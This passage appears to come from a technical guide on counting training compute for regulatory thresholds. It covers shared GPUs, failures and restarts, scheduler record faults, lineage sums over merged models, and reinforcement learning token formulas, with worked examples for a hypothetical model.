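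If none of these checks explains the gap, the optimiser, the part of the training software that determines how to change each weight, may be responsible. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon, an increasingly common optimiser that performs its own matrix multiplications, which 6ND leaves out. Doing these once per step would add only about 0.03% to the operations in the example model's pretraining, because each step processes nearly 300 million tokens. But in simple versions, every chip that holds part of a matrix repeats the work for the whole matrix. If 1,000 chips did this, the added operations would come to nearly 30%.

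### Averaging the estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare an average of the two with the threshold. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. The annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower unless the estimates are equal. If the two estimates for a model were 8.6×10^25 and 11.7×10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean would be just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean just below it.

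Averaging the two estimates is quick and prevents a developer from reporting only the lower one. It makes some sense for a regulator that can't inspect the records. But averaging works best when the errors in both estimates are random, and most of the known disagreements have specific causes. If the design figure is 4.8×10^25 and recomputation raises the hardware figure to 6.4×10^25, the geometric mean is 5.5×10^25, which is neither the number of operations the model required nor the number the chips performed. With the threefold overcount, the geometric mean would still be about 70% too high.

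A developer has the records to find out why the two estimates differ, so it should correct the faulty one and keep both original figures with an explanation. It doesn't need to explain every difference. Gaps of around 10%, for example, which were normal for large jobs on NVIDIA's clusters, are well within the Commission's 30% margin. If the developer needs a number before it has found the cause of a larger gap, it should use the higher estimate to decide whether a review is needed.

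## Dividing compute on shared clusters

The hardware formula gives the number of operations that a group of chips performed. If two jobs shared those chips, the developer also has to work out how much of the total belongs to each. Suppose 8,000 H100s run for 10 days at an average of 35% of their BF16 peak:

8,000 × 864,000 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 2.4×10^24 FLOP

If job A had the chips for three-quarters of the time and job B for the rest, dividing by time gives A 1.8×10^24 FLOP and B 0.6×10^24. This is accurate only if both jobs averaged the same FLOP per second while they had the chips. Whether the developer can check that depends on how the jobs shared the chips.

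### How jobs share accelerators

On many clusters, the scheduler gives each GPU to one job until the job ends. Jobs then have separate telemetry even when they share a node, and the developer only needs to know which job held which GPU. Clusters don't always keep that information. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored the Princeton cluster for several months but could match jobs to GPUs exactly for only the last ten days, so they excluded the earlier data.

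Jobs can also take turns on the same GPUs. If the scheduler swaps them every few hours, its log records when each turn started and ended, and the developer can apply the hardware formula to each turn separately. Suppose the counters showed 45% utilisation during job A's turns and 5% during job B's. The average is still 35%, but A performed 2.3×10^24 FLOP and B only 0.09×10^24. Dividing the total FLOP in proportion to time would have made B's figure seven times too high.

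In time-slicing, the GPU itself switches between processes (running programs). Each process's turn can be much shorter than 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval at which NVIDIA's monitoring software reports activity, so a single reading can mix activity from several processes.

Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* explains that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) can also send work from several containers to one GPU at the same time, instead of in turns. Shorter sampling intervals wouldn't separate the processes' usage in this case, because the counters add up everything the GPU is doing.

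Erben and colleagues think models rarely share a GPU in frontier training, because managing the memory is complicated. Smaller jobs have more reason to share. On the Princeton cluster, half the jobs kept the GPU's multiprocessors less than 5% active on average. A large developer is therefore more likely to have jobs sharing a GPU in experiments, evaluations and data generation than in pretraining.

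### What NVIDIA's tools can measure

| Type of sharing | What the developer can measure |
|---|---|
| One job per GPU, or long turns | Activity of each GPU, which the developer can match to a job |
| Hardware partitions | Activity of each partition |
| Time-slicing | Activity of the whole GPU, and in some versions the usage of each process |
| Concurrent processes under MPS | Activity of the whole GPU |

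Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own multiprocessors and memory. In an NVIDIA example, an A100, an older data-centre chip, has two partitions of 42 multiprocessors each. Tensor activity is about 95% in each partition but 82% for the whole GPU, because the partitions cover 84 of the 98 multiprocessors available in MIG mode.

The developer has to scale the published peak throughput to the number of multiprocessors each reading covers. Without partitions, the same A100 has 108 multiprocessors, so a partition with 42 of them has about 39% of the published peak. Multiplying the partition's 95% reading by the full peak would make its total 2.6 times too high. The whole-GPU reading needs a smaller correction, to 98/108 of the published peak.

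Under time-slicing, the number of GPUs a job requests is a poor guide to how much GPU time it gets. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, the GPU divides its time equally among processes, so a pod that runs three processes gets three times as much as a pod that runs one, regardless of how many shares each requests.

The same guide warns that NVIDIA's exporter, the program that passes GPU readings to Kubernetes monitoring systems, can't link readings to containers when time-slicing is on. This may be out of date, since NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* list per-process metrics for time-sharing and MIG as additions in a release after February 2026. The developer should test its own version of the exporter with two jobs of known size.

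Identical readings for every pod sharing a GPU are one sign that the monitoring has failed to separate their usage. A user reported this problem in the NVIDIA forum thread *DCGM-Exporter*. Adding the readings would count the same operations once for each pod. The user's chip was a GB10, which NVIDIA's monitoring software doesn't support, so data-centre chips may behave differently. Google Cloud avoids the ambiguity by reporting metrics for time-shared and MPS GPUs only per node.

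Some tools can measure GPU utilisation for each process, contrary to Erben and colleagues' claim that nobody can measure it for more than one. NVIDIA's *GRID Virtualization APIs* describes a query that returns each process's recent utilisation, although it doesn't work on GPUs with MIG enabled. AMD has added a reading of how much of the chip's compute units each process occupies. Both measurements show how busy a process kept the hardware and can help divide GPU time, but neither counts operations.

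MPS is the hardest case. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that monitoring tools attribute all the processes' activity to the MPS server, the program that coordinates them. User accounts don't distinguish the processes either, because by default all the processes on one server belong to the same user. An administrator can cap two processes at 70% and 30% of the GPU, but the caps don't reserve capacity, and the first process might use only 10%. On newer chips, the administrator can instead assign processes to fixed groups of multiprocessors, which at least establishes how much hardware they could use. Profiling tools still work under MPS, so the developer can measure the operations in a typical step of each process and multiply by the number of steps.

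### Choosing a division rule

| Rule | Fair when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive time | Jobs take turns and have similar utilisation | One job spends much of its turn waiting for data |
| Partition size | Jobs have fixed partitions and keep them similarly busy | A partition is idle, or one job is much less efficient |
| The application's own operation count | The software's formula fits the model | The formula is wrong, or some jobs have no count |
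| The whole amount to each job | The developer only needs an upper bound | Somebody adds the jobs' totals together |

Billing systems commonly divide costs by time or partition size. Red Hat (2026), for example, splits the cost of a partitioned GPU by the number of slices each pod uses. This is a fair way to charge, because nobody else can use a slice while a pod holds it. It is less suitable for dividing operations, since a pod may hold a slice for a week and compute almost nothing.

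The application's own count is usually the best basis for dividing compute between processes that run at the same time. Erben and colleagues also prefer counts based on the model's design when a developer has to attribute operations to particular training techniques. The developer can't check each job's count against the counters, but can check the sum. If job A's software counts 2.3×10^24 FLOP and job B's counts 0.5×10^24, the total is 2.8×10^24, more than the 2.4×10^24 from the counters. At least one of the three figures is wrong, and the developer should look for the cause before scaling the two counts down to fit.

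Assigning the whole amount to each job takes the least work. Jobs A and B would each get 2.4×10^24 FLOP, and neither can have used more than that if the hardware estimate is right. Suppose job A belongs to the example model and the developer hasn't included it in the total of 8.6×10^25. Adding the full amount gives 8.8×10^25, still well below 10^26, so the developer doesn't need to divide the shared compute. With six such jobs, the total would be just above 10^26, and the developer would need a better estimate for at least some of them.

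### Reinforcement learning on shared chips

In reinforcement learning, the same chips often alternate between generating answers and training on them. The scheduler lists this as one job, but utilisation can differ greatly between the two phases. A model generates text one token at a time, so the chips spend much of the generation phase fetching weights from memory.

Suppose the 8,000 H100s spend three-quarters of the 10 days generating at 15% utilisation and the rest training at 45%. They would perform about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, half in each phase. Splitting this total in proportion to time would assign three-quarters of it to generation.

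This mistake may not affect the model's total. The model being trained generates the answers, so the European Commission's rules and those of Erben and colleagues both count generation as well as training, and all of the job's compute counts toward that one model. The developer still needs to divide the compute between the two phases to keep separate records for each category of work. If the phases use different number formats, it also needs to know when each one ran.

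The training software can log when each phase starts and ends. One reading per second is enough for phases that last several minutes. If the phases overlap on the same GPU, the developer has to count the generated tokens instead and multiply by the number of operations per token.

### Services that generate data for several models

A developer may run one model as a shared service that generates training data for several teams, answers customers and grades evaluations. The scheduler records all this work as a single job that runs for months under the service's account. The service also processes requests from different teams in the same batch, so the chips' counters can't measure each team's use separately.

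The service has to label each request with the dataset or run it is for, and log how many tokens it reads and writes. The developer can then use the token counts to divide the service's operations among the datasets and runs. Dividing by the number of requests would be much less accurate, since one request may produce a sentence and another a long mathematical proof. Retries and rejected answers need the same label as the answers the team kept.

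Data generated once may help to train several models. Suppose such a service produced the example model's synthetic data, which took 0.6×10^25 FLOP, and the developer used all of it for both the example model and the coding model. Under the Commission's rules, the totals are:

| | Without synthetic data (FLOP) | With synthetic data (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | 8.6×10^25 | 9.2×10^25 |
| Coding model | 5.3×10^25 | 5.9×10^25 |
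| All work on the cluster | 9.1×10^25 | 9.7×10^25 |

Each model gets the full 0.6×10^25 because each learnt from the whole dataset. The example model gains just as much from the data when the coding model also uses it. If the developer divided the amount by the number of models, it could lower every model's total by training another small model on the same data. But the cluster generated the data only once, so the table of runs lists the generation once, with links to both models in the table of models.

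If the coding team had taken a random tenth of the dataset, a reasonable share for the coding model would be a tenth of the generation compute, including the compute used for rejected samples. If the team had instead searched the whole dataset for the best tenth, the Commission's reason for counting rejected samples would apply, and all of the generation compute should count toward the coding model.

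### Idle reservations and changing job sizes

A team may reserve machines before its job is ready or keep them afterwards in case the job has to restart. This time costs money but adds no operations. If the 8,000 H100s were reserved for 10 days and the job ran for seven at 35% utilisation, it performed 1.7×10^24 FLOP. Applying the 35% to all 10 days would give 2.4×10^24 FLOP, which is 43% too high because the machines were idle for three of those days.

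If the scheduler lends idle machines to a lower-priority job, the operations that job performs count toward it, even if the accounting system charges the machines to the team that reserved them.

Shorter gaps occur while jobs are running. Sheinberg and colleagues describe a job, probably AI training, that left its 16 GPUs idle for about one second in every seven over 12 hours, and they suggest filling such gaps with other work. This would save machine time, but the job would then share GPUs it had previously used alone. Readings averaged over 30 seconds would include both jobs' operations, and the developer could easily attribute all the operations to the larger job.

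Some jobs grow or shrink while they run, so the developer needs to calculate GPU-days separately for each size and add the results. For example, a job that uses 8,000 GPUs for six days and 4,000 GPUs for four days uses 64,000 GPU-days. Multiplying its largest size by its full duration gives 80,000, which is 25% too high.

The scheduler may not record every change in a job's GPU use. After a failure, training software can continue on 6,000 GPUs while the job is still allocated 8,000, and only the telemetry would show that the other 2,000 are idle. Under time-slicing, a job's share of a GPU also changes whenever another process on that GPU starts or stops. The share drops from a half to a third when a second competing process starts, so a single percentage for the whole job would be wrong.

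### Using separate hardware

A developer can avoid most of these divisions by running work that counts toward a model on different machines from work that doesn't. Erben and colleagues note that developers would have to separate the work this way if regulators excluded particular techniques from the count, because the chips' readings can't distinguish between parallel processes. They consider this a drawback of such exclusions, which they advise against, and warn that the separation could slow communication between the two groups of machines.

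Using separate machines for training and generation could slow reinforcement learning considerably. With 16-bit weights, the example model takes up 400 gigabytes, and the training machines would have to send updated weights to the generation machines repeatedly. The two groups might also have to wait for each other. In the earlier example, 8,000 H100s spent 7.5 days generating and 2.5 days training. If the developer assigned 6,000 to generation and 2,000 to training, and the two groups still took turns, each phase would take 10 days and the whole job would take 20 days instead of 10. Generating the next answers during training would avoid much of the delay, but those answers would come from slightly outdated weights.

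Evaluations, customer services and data generation by a fixed model are much easier to separate from training than reinforcement learning is, because they exchange mostly text with the training machines and don't need new weights after every update. A developer could run them on their own machines, leave reinforcement learning on shared chips, and log its phases.

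## Accounting for preemption, failures and restarts

A large training run rarely goes a full day without stopping. Most developers train synchronously, so all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next, and a single faulty chip halts the whole run. The developer then replaces the faulty machine, restarts the program on every machine and loads the last checkpoint. The chips have to repeat any steps the run took after that checkpoint.

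Preemption can lose less work than a failure because the scheduler may give notice. The University of Utah's *Automatic Job Requeuing (Checkpointing)* describes how a program can save a checkpoint when Slurm signals that its time is running out, and then return to the queue.

To account for interruptions, the developer has to divide a run's machine time into four parts:

- useful steps, whose updates the final weights inherit;
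- repeated steps, which the chips perform a second time because an interruption destroyed the first result;
- rolled-back steps, which the team discards on purpose;
- restart time, when the accelerators wait for the run to resume.

Teams usually roll a run back because a fault has damaged the weights. A chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the cause can be hard to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Meta, describes 37 interruptions from numerical faults. The team traced all 37 to seven machines after investigations that took from several hours to several days.

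Other rollbacks are routine. Engineers sometimes go back several steps after changing the code to check that the new version gives exactly the same results, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days because of faults and planned changes.

### What interruptions cost the example model

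Suppose the example model's 70 days of pretraining contain only useful steps, and interruptions add to the calendar time. The run stops 700 times and saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes. If a failure is equally likely at any point between checkpoints, each failure loses about 5 minutes of work on average, or 58 hours in total. Each restart takes another 10 minutes. The team also discovers a damaged set of weights and discards three days of training.

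| Part of the run | Days | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful steps | 70.0 | 4.80×10^25 |
| Repeated steps | 2.4 | 0.17×10^25 |
| Rolled-back steps | 3.0 | 0.21×10^25 |
| Restarts | 4.9 | Almost none |
| Total | 80.3 | 5.18×10^25 |

The repeated steps add 3.5% to the compute. The single rollback adds more compute than all 700 failures together. The restarts take twice as long as the repeated steps and leave the machines idle for the equivalent of 7% of the 70 days, but add almost no operations.

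The time between checkpoints largely determines how much work the chips repeat. Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, a system that saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. With such a system, the example run would lose about half a step per failure, and the repeated work would fall from 3.5% to about 0.25%.

### Interruption rates in large runs

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run is the usual reference point. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), it used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, but spent more than 90% of its time on effective training. At the same rate per GPU, the example model would have about 660 interruptions in 70 days, so 700 is realistic for that generation of clusters.

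Meta's later figures are better. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, training the example model would be interrupted about 400 times if each server holds eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and GPU memory was the most common single source.

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions per day | Productive share of time |
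|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 7.8 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | Not reported | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | About 9 | 95–97% |
| Meta, synchronous training | About 100,000 | 80 | 44% |
| Meta, fault-tolerant training | About 98,000 | 80 | 80% |

Salpekar and colleagues calculated the 44% from an expected failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs and a 10-minute restart after each one, which leaves 8 minutes in 18 for training. Their alternative divides the GPUs into groups, called replicas, that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue. In one experiment on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, from which they calculated the 80%.

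Even 44% is too optimistic for synchronous training, because it leaves out repeated steps. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes another recovery method, estimates that a failure at this scale would destroy 16.7 minutes of work on average, since Meta commonly saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and a step takes about 20 seconds. But the run couldn't lose that much new work each time, because it would train for only about 8 minutes between a restart and the next failure. Most attempts would still end before saving a checkpoint, so the chips' counters would record far more operations than the final model needed.

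The number of failures per day also grew faster than the cluster. With eight GPUs per server, a failure every 18 minutes is 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the per-server rate at 32,000 GPUs. A developer that moves to a much larger cluster should therefore measure its losses again instead of scaling up its earlier measurements.

The share of operations lost can't be read directly from published figures for productive time. Wan and colleagues count detection, diagnosis, restarting and repeated steps as unproductive, but only the repeated steps involve many operations. For ByteDance's best result, the extra compute would therefore be less than the 3% of time lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes more than 44,000 failures to that one job, which would mean a failure every three minutes, but Wan and colleagues collected their incident statistics from 778,135 jobs.

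Restart times vary too. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training performance, uses historical averages of 141 seconds to restart only a process, 262 seconds for a pod and 307 seconds for a whole job. With its mix of faults, the average is just under 4 minutes. At ByteDance, putting a whole job back in the queue took about 8 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 13 minutes on 16,384. Keeping the machines and replacing only the code took about a minute. The example's 10 minutes is therefore reasonable for a full requeue, but a few faults take much longer to resolve. ByteDance needed 71 minutes on average when a calculation produced invalid numbers.

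Reinforcement learning can lose less time, because a failed generation machine needn't stop the others. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that replacing one such machine takes 119 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### How each method treats lost work

The three ways of estimating the example's pretraining compute give different totals:

| Method | What it includes | Pretraining (FLOP) |
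|---|---|---|
| 6ND with the final checkpoint's token count | Useful steps | 4.8×10^25 |
| The chips' counters, without recomputation | Useful, repeated and rolled-back steps | 5.2×10^25 |
| Allocated time × 40% utilisation | All steps, and restarts as if the chips had been training | 5.5×10^25 |

The final checkpoint's token counter omits lost work because it reverts to the saved value whenever the run loads an earlier checkpoint. If the developer instead adds up the tokens in each attempt's log, the total includes the lost steps.

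The chips' counters include every operation, even if its result is later lost. Allocated time gives the highest figure because the developer has applied the training utilisation of 40% to 4.9 days when the chips were idle. Averaging utilisation over all 80.3 days, including the restarts, would lower the result to 5.2×10^25.

Hangs can cause the same error. According to Wan and colleagues, a hung job may log nothing until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Tensor activity would be close to zero during that time, but GPU utilisation could stay high because communication software commonly keeps checking for data.

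The developer can account for the gap between the first two totals by comparing step numbers across attempts. The example model takes 140,000 steps, so a step uses about 3.4×10^20 FLOP and lasts 43 seconds, and a checkpoint every 10 minutes means one every 14 steps. Five consecutive records might look like this:

| Attempt | Checkpoint loaded | Last step reached | Compared with the previous attempt |
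|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,008 | 50,211 | |
| B | 50,204 | 50,409 | 7 steps repeated |
| C | 50,400 | 50,604 | 9 steps repeated |
| D | 44,604 | 44,810 | 6,000 steps rolled back |
| E | 45,010 | 45,205 | 200 steps missing |

An overlap shorter than the checkpoint interval is normal after a failure. An overlap of 6,000 steps means somebody chose an old checkpoint or many saves failed, and the developer should record the reason. A gap, like the one before attempt E, means a record is missing.

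The last step reached has to come from the training log, because using the last saved checkpoint would make every ordinary overlap look like zero. The log still omits the step in progress when the run stopped, but half a step for each of 700 interruptions is only about 1.2×10^23 FLOP.

### Whether rolled-back steps count

Erben and colleagues don't mention rolled-back or repeated steps, but their general test would exclude both, because the discarded steps didn't update the final model's parameters or produce training inputs for it. A rollback is also, in effect, a short discarded branch, and both they and the Frontier Model Forum exclude discarded branches.

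The guidance's hardware formula doesn't fit this test well because it multiplies by the total duration of training and doesn't subtract discarded work. A developer following the guidance could get 4.8×10^25 FLOP from the model's design and 5.2×10^25 or more from the hardware.

The European Commission counts compute if it contributed to the model's capabilities. Steps lost in a hardware failure contributed nothing. After a rollback, the team may have learnt to skip a damaged batch of data, but the Commission excludes work that helps only through lessons people learn. Its exception for recomputation covers calculations that chips repeat to save memory, so it doesn't settle whether lost steps count. Casper and colleagues' broad rule would include all the lost work, and California's statute has no rule for it.

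On the most reasonable reading, the European rules therefore exclude lost steps from the total. The developer should still list them separately, because a discarded checkpoint can be used later. If the team averages its weights into the final model, Erben and colleagues' rule for merged models would count the steps that produced that checkpoint.

For the EU, the choice makes little difference. Even the gap between 4.8×10^25 and 5.5×10^25 is about 15%, half the margin of error that the Commission allows. The choice matters more for the American threshold. Adding the repeated and rolled-back steps raises the example model's total from 8.6×10^25 to 9.0×10^25 FLOP. If the developer also includes the synthetic data and uses allocated time for pretraining, which counts operations that no chip performed, the total is 9.9×10^25. Similar restart losses in the two later stages would then push the estimate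 over 10^26.

### Faults in the records

When Slurm requeues an interrupted job, the job keeps its number but gets a new SLUID and a new submission time. According to SchedMD's manual, the OriginalSLUID stays the same when a job changes size but changes when Slurm requeues it, so the developer can't use it to join attempts across failures. If an engineer submits a new job instead, the job number changes as well, and only the checkpoints link the two attempts.

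A requeued job's script starts again from the beginning, according to SchedMD's *sbatch*, so the script has to find the latest checkpoint itself. If it doesn't, the run starts from scratch under the same job number. The developer can detect this by looking for a step counter that returns to zero.

Slurm's default accounting query leaves out a requeued job's earlier attempts, so it can also leave out the nodes they used. In the support ticket *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, Jeschonek (2023) reported that a node's own log showed it had worked on a job, but the accounting query didn't list the node. SchedMD reproduced the effect by requeuing a job that then moved to another node. To a developer using this query, the first node's telemetry would seem to belong to no job.

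To test for hidden attempts, the developer can run the query with and without the option to show duplicates and compare the accelerator-hours. A job should have one more record than it has restarts, not counting records that Slurm creates when a job changes size. Older records may lack the restart count. *Record Restart Count in Database* (Edmon, 2022) asked SchedMD to store it because Slurm then showed it only in the live queue. The current manual lists it among the accounting fields.

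Billing scripts are a poor substitute for this check. In the mailing-list thread *Best way to accurately calculate the CPU usage of an account*, an administrator found that a script for charging users missed requeued attempts, and wanted the option to exclude any that ended because a node failed. Excluding them may be fair to customers, but the chips still performed the operations in those attempts, and many of the training steps may be preserved in a checkpoint.

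If the scheduler or its database crashes, a job can be left without an end time and seem to run indefinitely. Casco (2023), in *Job continuing to use cpu minutes after completion*, describes a job that failed within a second of starting but still appeared to be using machine time nine days later.

Jacobsen (2017) found a much larger case at NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, and reported it in *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs*. The records showed almost 36 hours of use for one job on 5,000 nodes. After Jacobsen entered an end time by hand, they showed six and a half minutes. The machine had seemed to deliver twice its maximum possible hours in a day, which revealed the fault. Slurm's check for such jobs had missed this one because it was marked as completed, and the check looked only for jobs marked as running or pending.

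On the example cluster, a false record of 36 hours on all 20,000 accelerators would add about 1.0×10^24 FLOP to an estimate based on allocated time. The developer should search for every job that has no end time and is no longer in the live queue, whatever its recorded state.

Slurm's automatic repair can cause the opposite error. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, it sets the end time to the latest of the job's start, eligible and submission times, so a job that ran for days can end up with a duration of zero. SchedMD gave a user the same warning in *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs* (Steve, 2018). The alternative was to restore the real duration by hand from the emails Slurm had sent when the jobs finished. A developer can instead take the end time from the last entry in the training log or the last active telemetry reading. A job with a zero duration but thousands of logged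 steps has probably been through the automatic repair.

The number of machines in a run can also change without a new job starting. By default, Slurm ends the whole job if one node fails, but a user can tell it to keep the remaining nodes. Salpekar and colleagues' system lets thousands of GPUs leave and rejoin a run. The developer can check for such changes by comparing the number of accelerators in the job's record with the number that show tensor activity.

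Such changes also affect the design estimate if the developer calculates tokens by multiplying the number of steps by a fixed batch size. Salpekar and colleagues use 10 to 20 replicas, so a step with one replica missing processes 5–10% less data. A replica that has just rejoined contributes nothing to its first step because it is still loading the latest weights. If one replica in 16 were missing for a tenth of the steps, this method would overstate the run's compute by about 0.6%. The developer can avoid the error by adding up the tokens each replica processed.

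## Adding up continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Once each training run has a compute figure, the developer can add up the runs behind each model. This is simple when every stage starts where the previous one ended. It is harder when two models share the same pretraining, or when a team combines two models into a third, because the developer can count the same operations twice. Reinforcement learning is also hard to total, because several models may take part in one run and much of their output is never used in the training step.

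### The lineage sum

A developer can draw a model's history as a graph, in which each point is a checkpoint and each arrow between two points, called an edge, is the training that turned one checkpoint into the other. The edge carries the number of operations. For the example model and the coding model, the graph has four edges:

| Edge | Starts from | Ends at | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
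| Pretraining | Random weights | A | 4.8×10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | A | B | 1.8×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | B | C, the example model | 2.0×10^25 |
| Fine-tuning for coding | A | D, the coding model | 0.5×10^25 |

The continued pretraining figure comes from the usual formula: 6 operations × 2×10^11 parameters × 1.5×10^13 tokens.

A model's total is the sum of all the distinct edges among its ancestors, each counted once. A short algorithm finds it:

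1. Put the model's final checkpoint on a list.
2. Take a checkpoint off the list and find every edge that ends there.
3. For each of those edges that hasn't been counted yet, add its operations to the total, mark it as counted, and put its starting checkpoint on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Starting from C, the algorithm finds reinforcement learning, continued pretraining and pretraining, which add up to 8.6×10^25 FLOP. Starting from D, it finds 5.3×10^25.

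Suppose the developer averages the weights of C and D to try to combine their skills in one model. The averaging takes less than 10^12 operations, a negligible amount. Adding the two parents' totals would give 13.9×10^25 FLOP, above the American threshold of 10^26. But both parents descend from A, so that sum counts A's pretraining twice, although the cluster performed it only once. The algorithm reaches A through both parents, counts the pretraining only the first time, and gets a total of 9.1×10^25 FLOP.

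Each checkpoint therefore needs a link to its parents as well as a running total. The totals 8.6 and 5.3 alone don't show how much compute the two models share.

If a branch starts partway through a run, as the learning-rate test did, the developer has to split that run's edge at the branch point. A private synthetic dataset can also be a point in the graph, with an edge for the computation that generated it. Under the European rules, the search should stop after that edge, because the training of the model that generated the data doesn't count.

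Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, has a history of this shape. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for every stage. The base for the 32-billion-parameter models took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, a reasoning model took another 97,000, and an instruction-following model another 7,000. Adding the two models' full histories counts the base twice and gives 2.35 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the 1.22 million actually used.

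The Olmo base also contains a merge. The team fine-tuned it twice, at two learning rates, and combined the results. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Both belong in the total of every later model because the final weights derive from both, although one might look like a discarded experiment in the scheduler's log.

### Counting a reinforcement learning run

For pretraining, the developer needs to know how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trained on. Reinforcement learning needs separate counts for the tokens the model generates, the tokens it trains on, and the tokens that any helper model processes:

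C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T + 2 × M × S

N is the number of parameters in the model being trained, G the number of generated tokens and T the number of training tokens. M is the number of parameters in a helper model and S the number of tokens it processes. Each additional helper model needs its own term. Generation takes two operations per parameter because it uses only the forward pass.

The example model generates 2×10^13 tokens, which takes 0.8×10^25 FLOP. It trains on half of them, which takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how the total would change under other counting methods or run designs.

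| What the developer counts | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Whole model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All generation, and training on half the tokens | 2.0×10^25 | 8.6×10^25 |
| Training only | 1.2×10^25 | 7.8×10^25 |
| Generation and training for the kept half only | 1.6×10^25 | 8.2×10^25 |
| Six operations for every generated token | 2.4×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 |
| The first row, plus a frozen copy of the model that processes the training tokens | 2.4×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 |
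| The row above, plus a reward model of equal size that scores every generated token | 3.2×10^25 | 9.8×10^25 |

Discarded answers are easy to leave out of the compute total because the training software never receives them. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model answer the same question several times and compare the scores. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the software may drop the whole group. The count of generated tokens therefore has to come from the software that generates the answers.

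The developer should count tokens rather than answers, because answers vary widely in length. In one run described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on training models to reason in Cantonese, the average answer had about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384. Multiplying the number of answers by the limit would give a generation figure more than four times too high. For very long answers, the developer should also include the attention term that 2N and 6N leave out. If every answer from the example model ran to 131,072 tokens, including attention would raise the reinforcement learning figure from 2.0×10^25 to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

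Helper models can add almost no compute or a substantial amount. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, calculating the rewards took only 0.003 hours over 150 training steps. Calculating the probability of each token in the answers required extra forward passes and took 16% of the time for one model and 28% for another.

Sometimes the same model is both teacher and student. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, describes inserting a hint at the point where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the tools it could have used. The model's predictions with the hint then serve as the teacher for the same model without the hint. A developer that counted only one forward pass for those tokens would leave out the teacher's forward pass.

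### Why chip time is misleading

Generation usually takes most of a reinforcement learning run's time. In the later stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 81% of a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In the first stage, where answers were shorter, it took only 37% and 23%. A survey by Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, likewise finds that the share depends on the model's size, the task, the length of the answers and the number of attempts per question, so a developer can't rely on a standard percentage taken from another run.

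Generation's share of the operations is smaller than its share of the time, because chips perform far fewer operations per second when generating than when training. In the example, generation accounts for 40% of the reinforcement learning operations. If the chips achieved 10% utilisation while generating and 40% while training, generation would take 73% of the time. By the token formula, generation takes more operations than training only if the model generates more than three tokens for every one it trains on.

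Applying a pretraining utilisation figure to a reinforcement learning job can therefore cause a large error. At the speeds just given, the example's utilisation would average about 18% over the whole run. A developer that assumed 40% would calculate 4.4×10^25 FLOP instead of 2.0×10^25, and would conclude that the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. To convert operations to cost, Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

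The Olmo 3 reasoning model may show a wider gap. Morrison and colleagues report 95,900 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter version, about 9% as many as its pretraining. But the chips assigned to training sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new answers. The model trained on roughly 18.7 billion tokens in this stage. At eight operations per parameter per token, two for generation and six for training, that is about 4.8×10^21 FLOP, or 0.4% of the pretraining operations. Including discarded answers and attention would raise this share somewhat, but even five generated tokens for every training token would bring it only to about 0.8%.

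Failed and experimental runs make the hours even harder to interpret. The final run of the mixture-of-experts model in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,223 GPU-hours, and failed attempts took another 775. In the Olmo project, about 8% of the GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning went into the final runs, compared with 32% for pretraining. Adding up every job labelled "reinforcement learning" would have overstated the final runs' hours about twelvefold. The graph avoids this error because an abandoned experiment has no path to the released checkpoint.

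### How much reinforcement learning adds

The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning and similar stages now ranges from almost nothing to most of the total:

| Model | Stage | Size of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 405B | Preference training | About 0.001% of the original model's training operations |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | Reinforcement learning | 8% of the model's GPU-hours |
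| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About a fifth of pretraining compute |
| Example model | Reinforcement learning | 23% of total operations |
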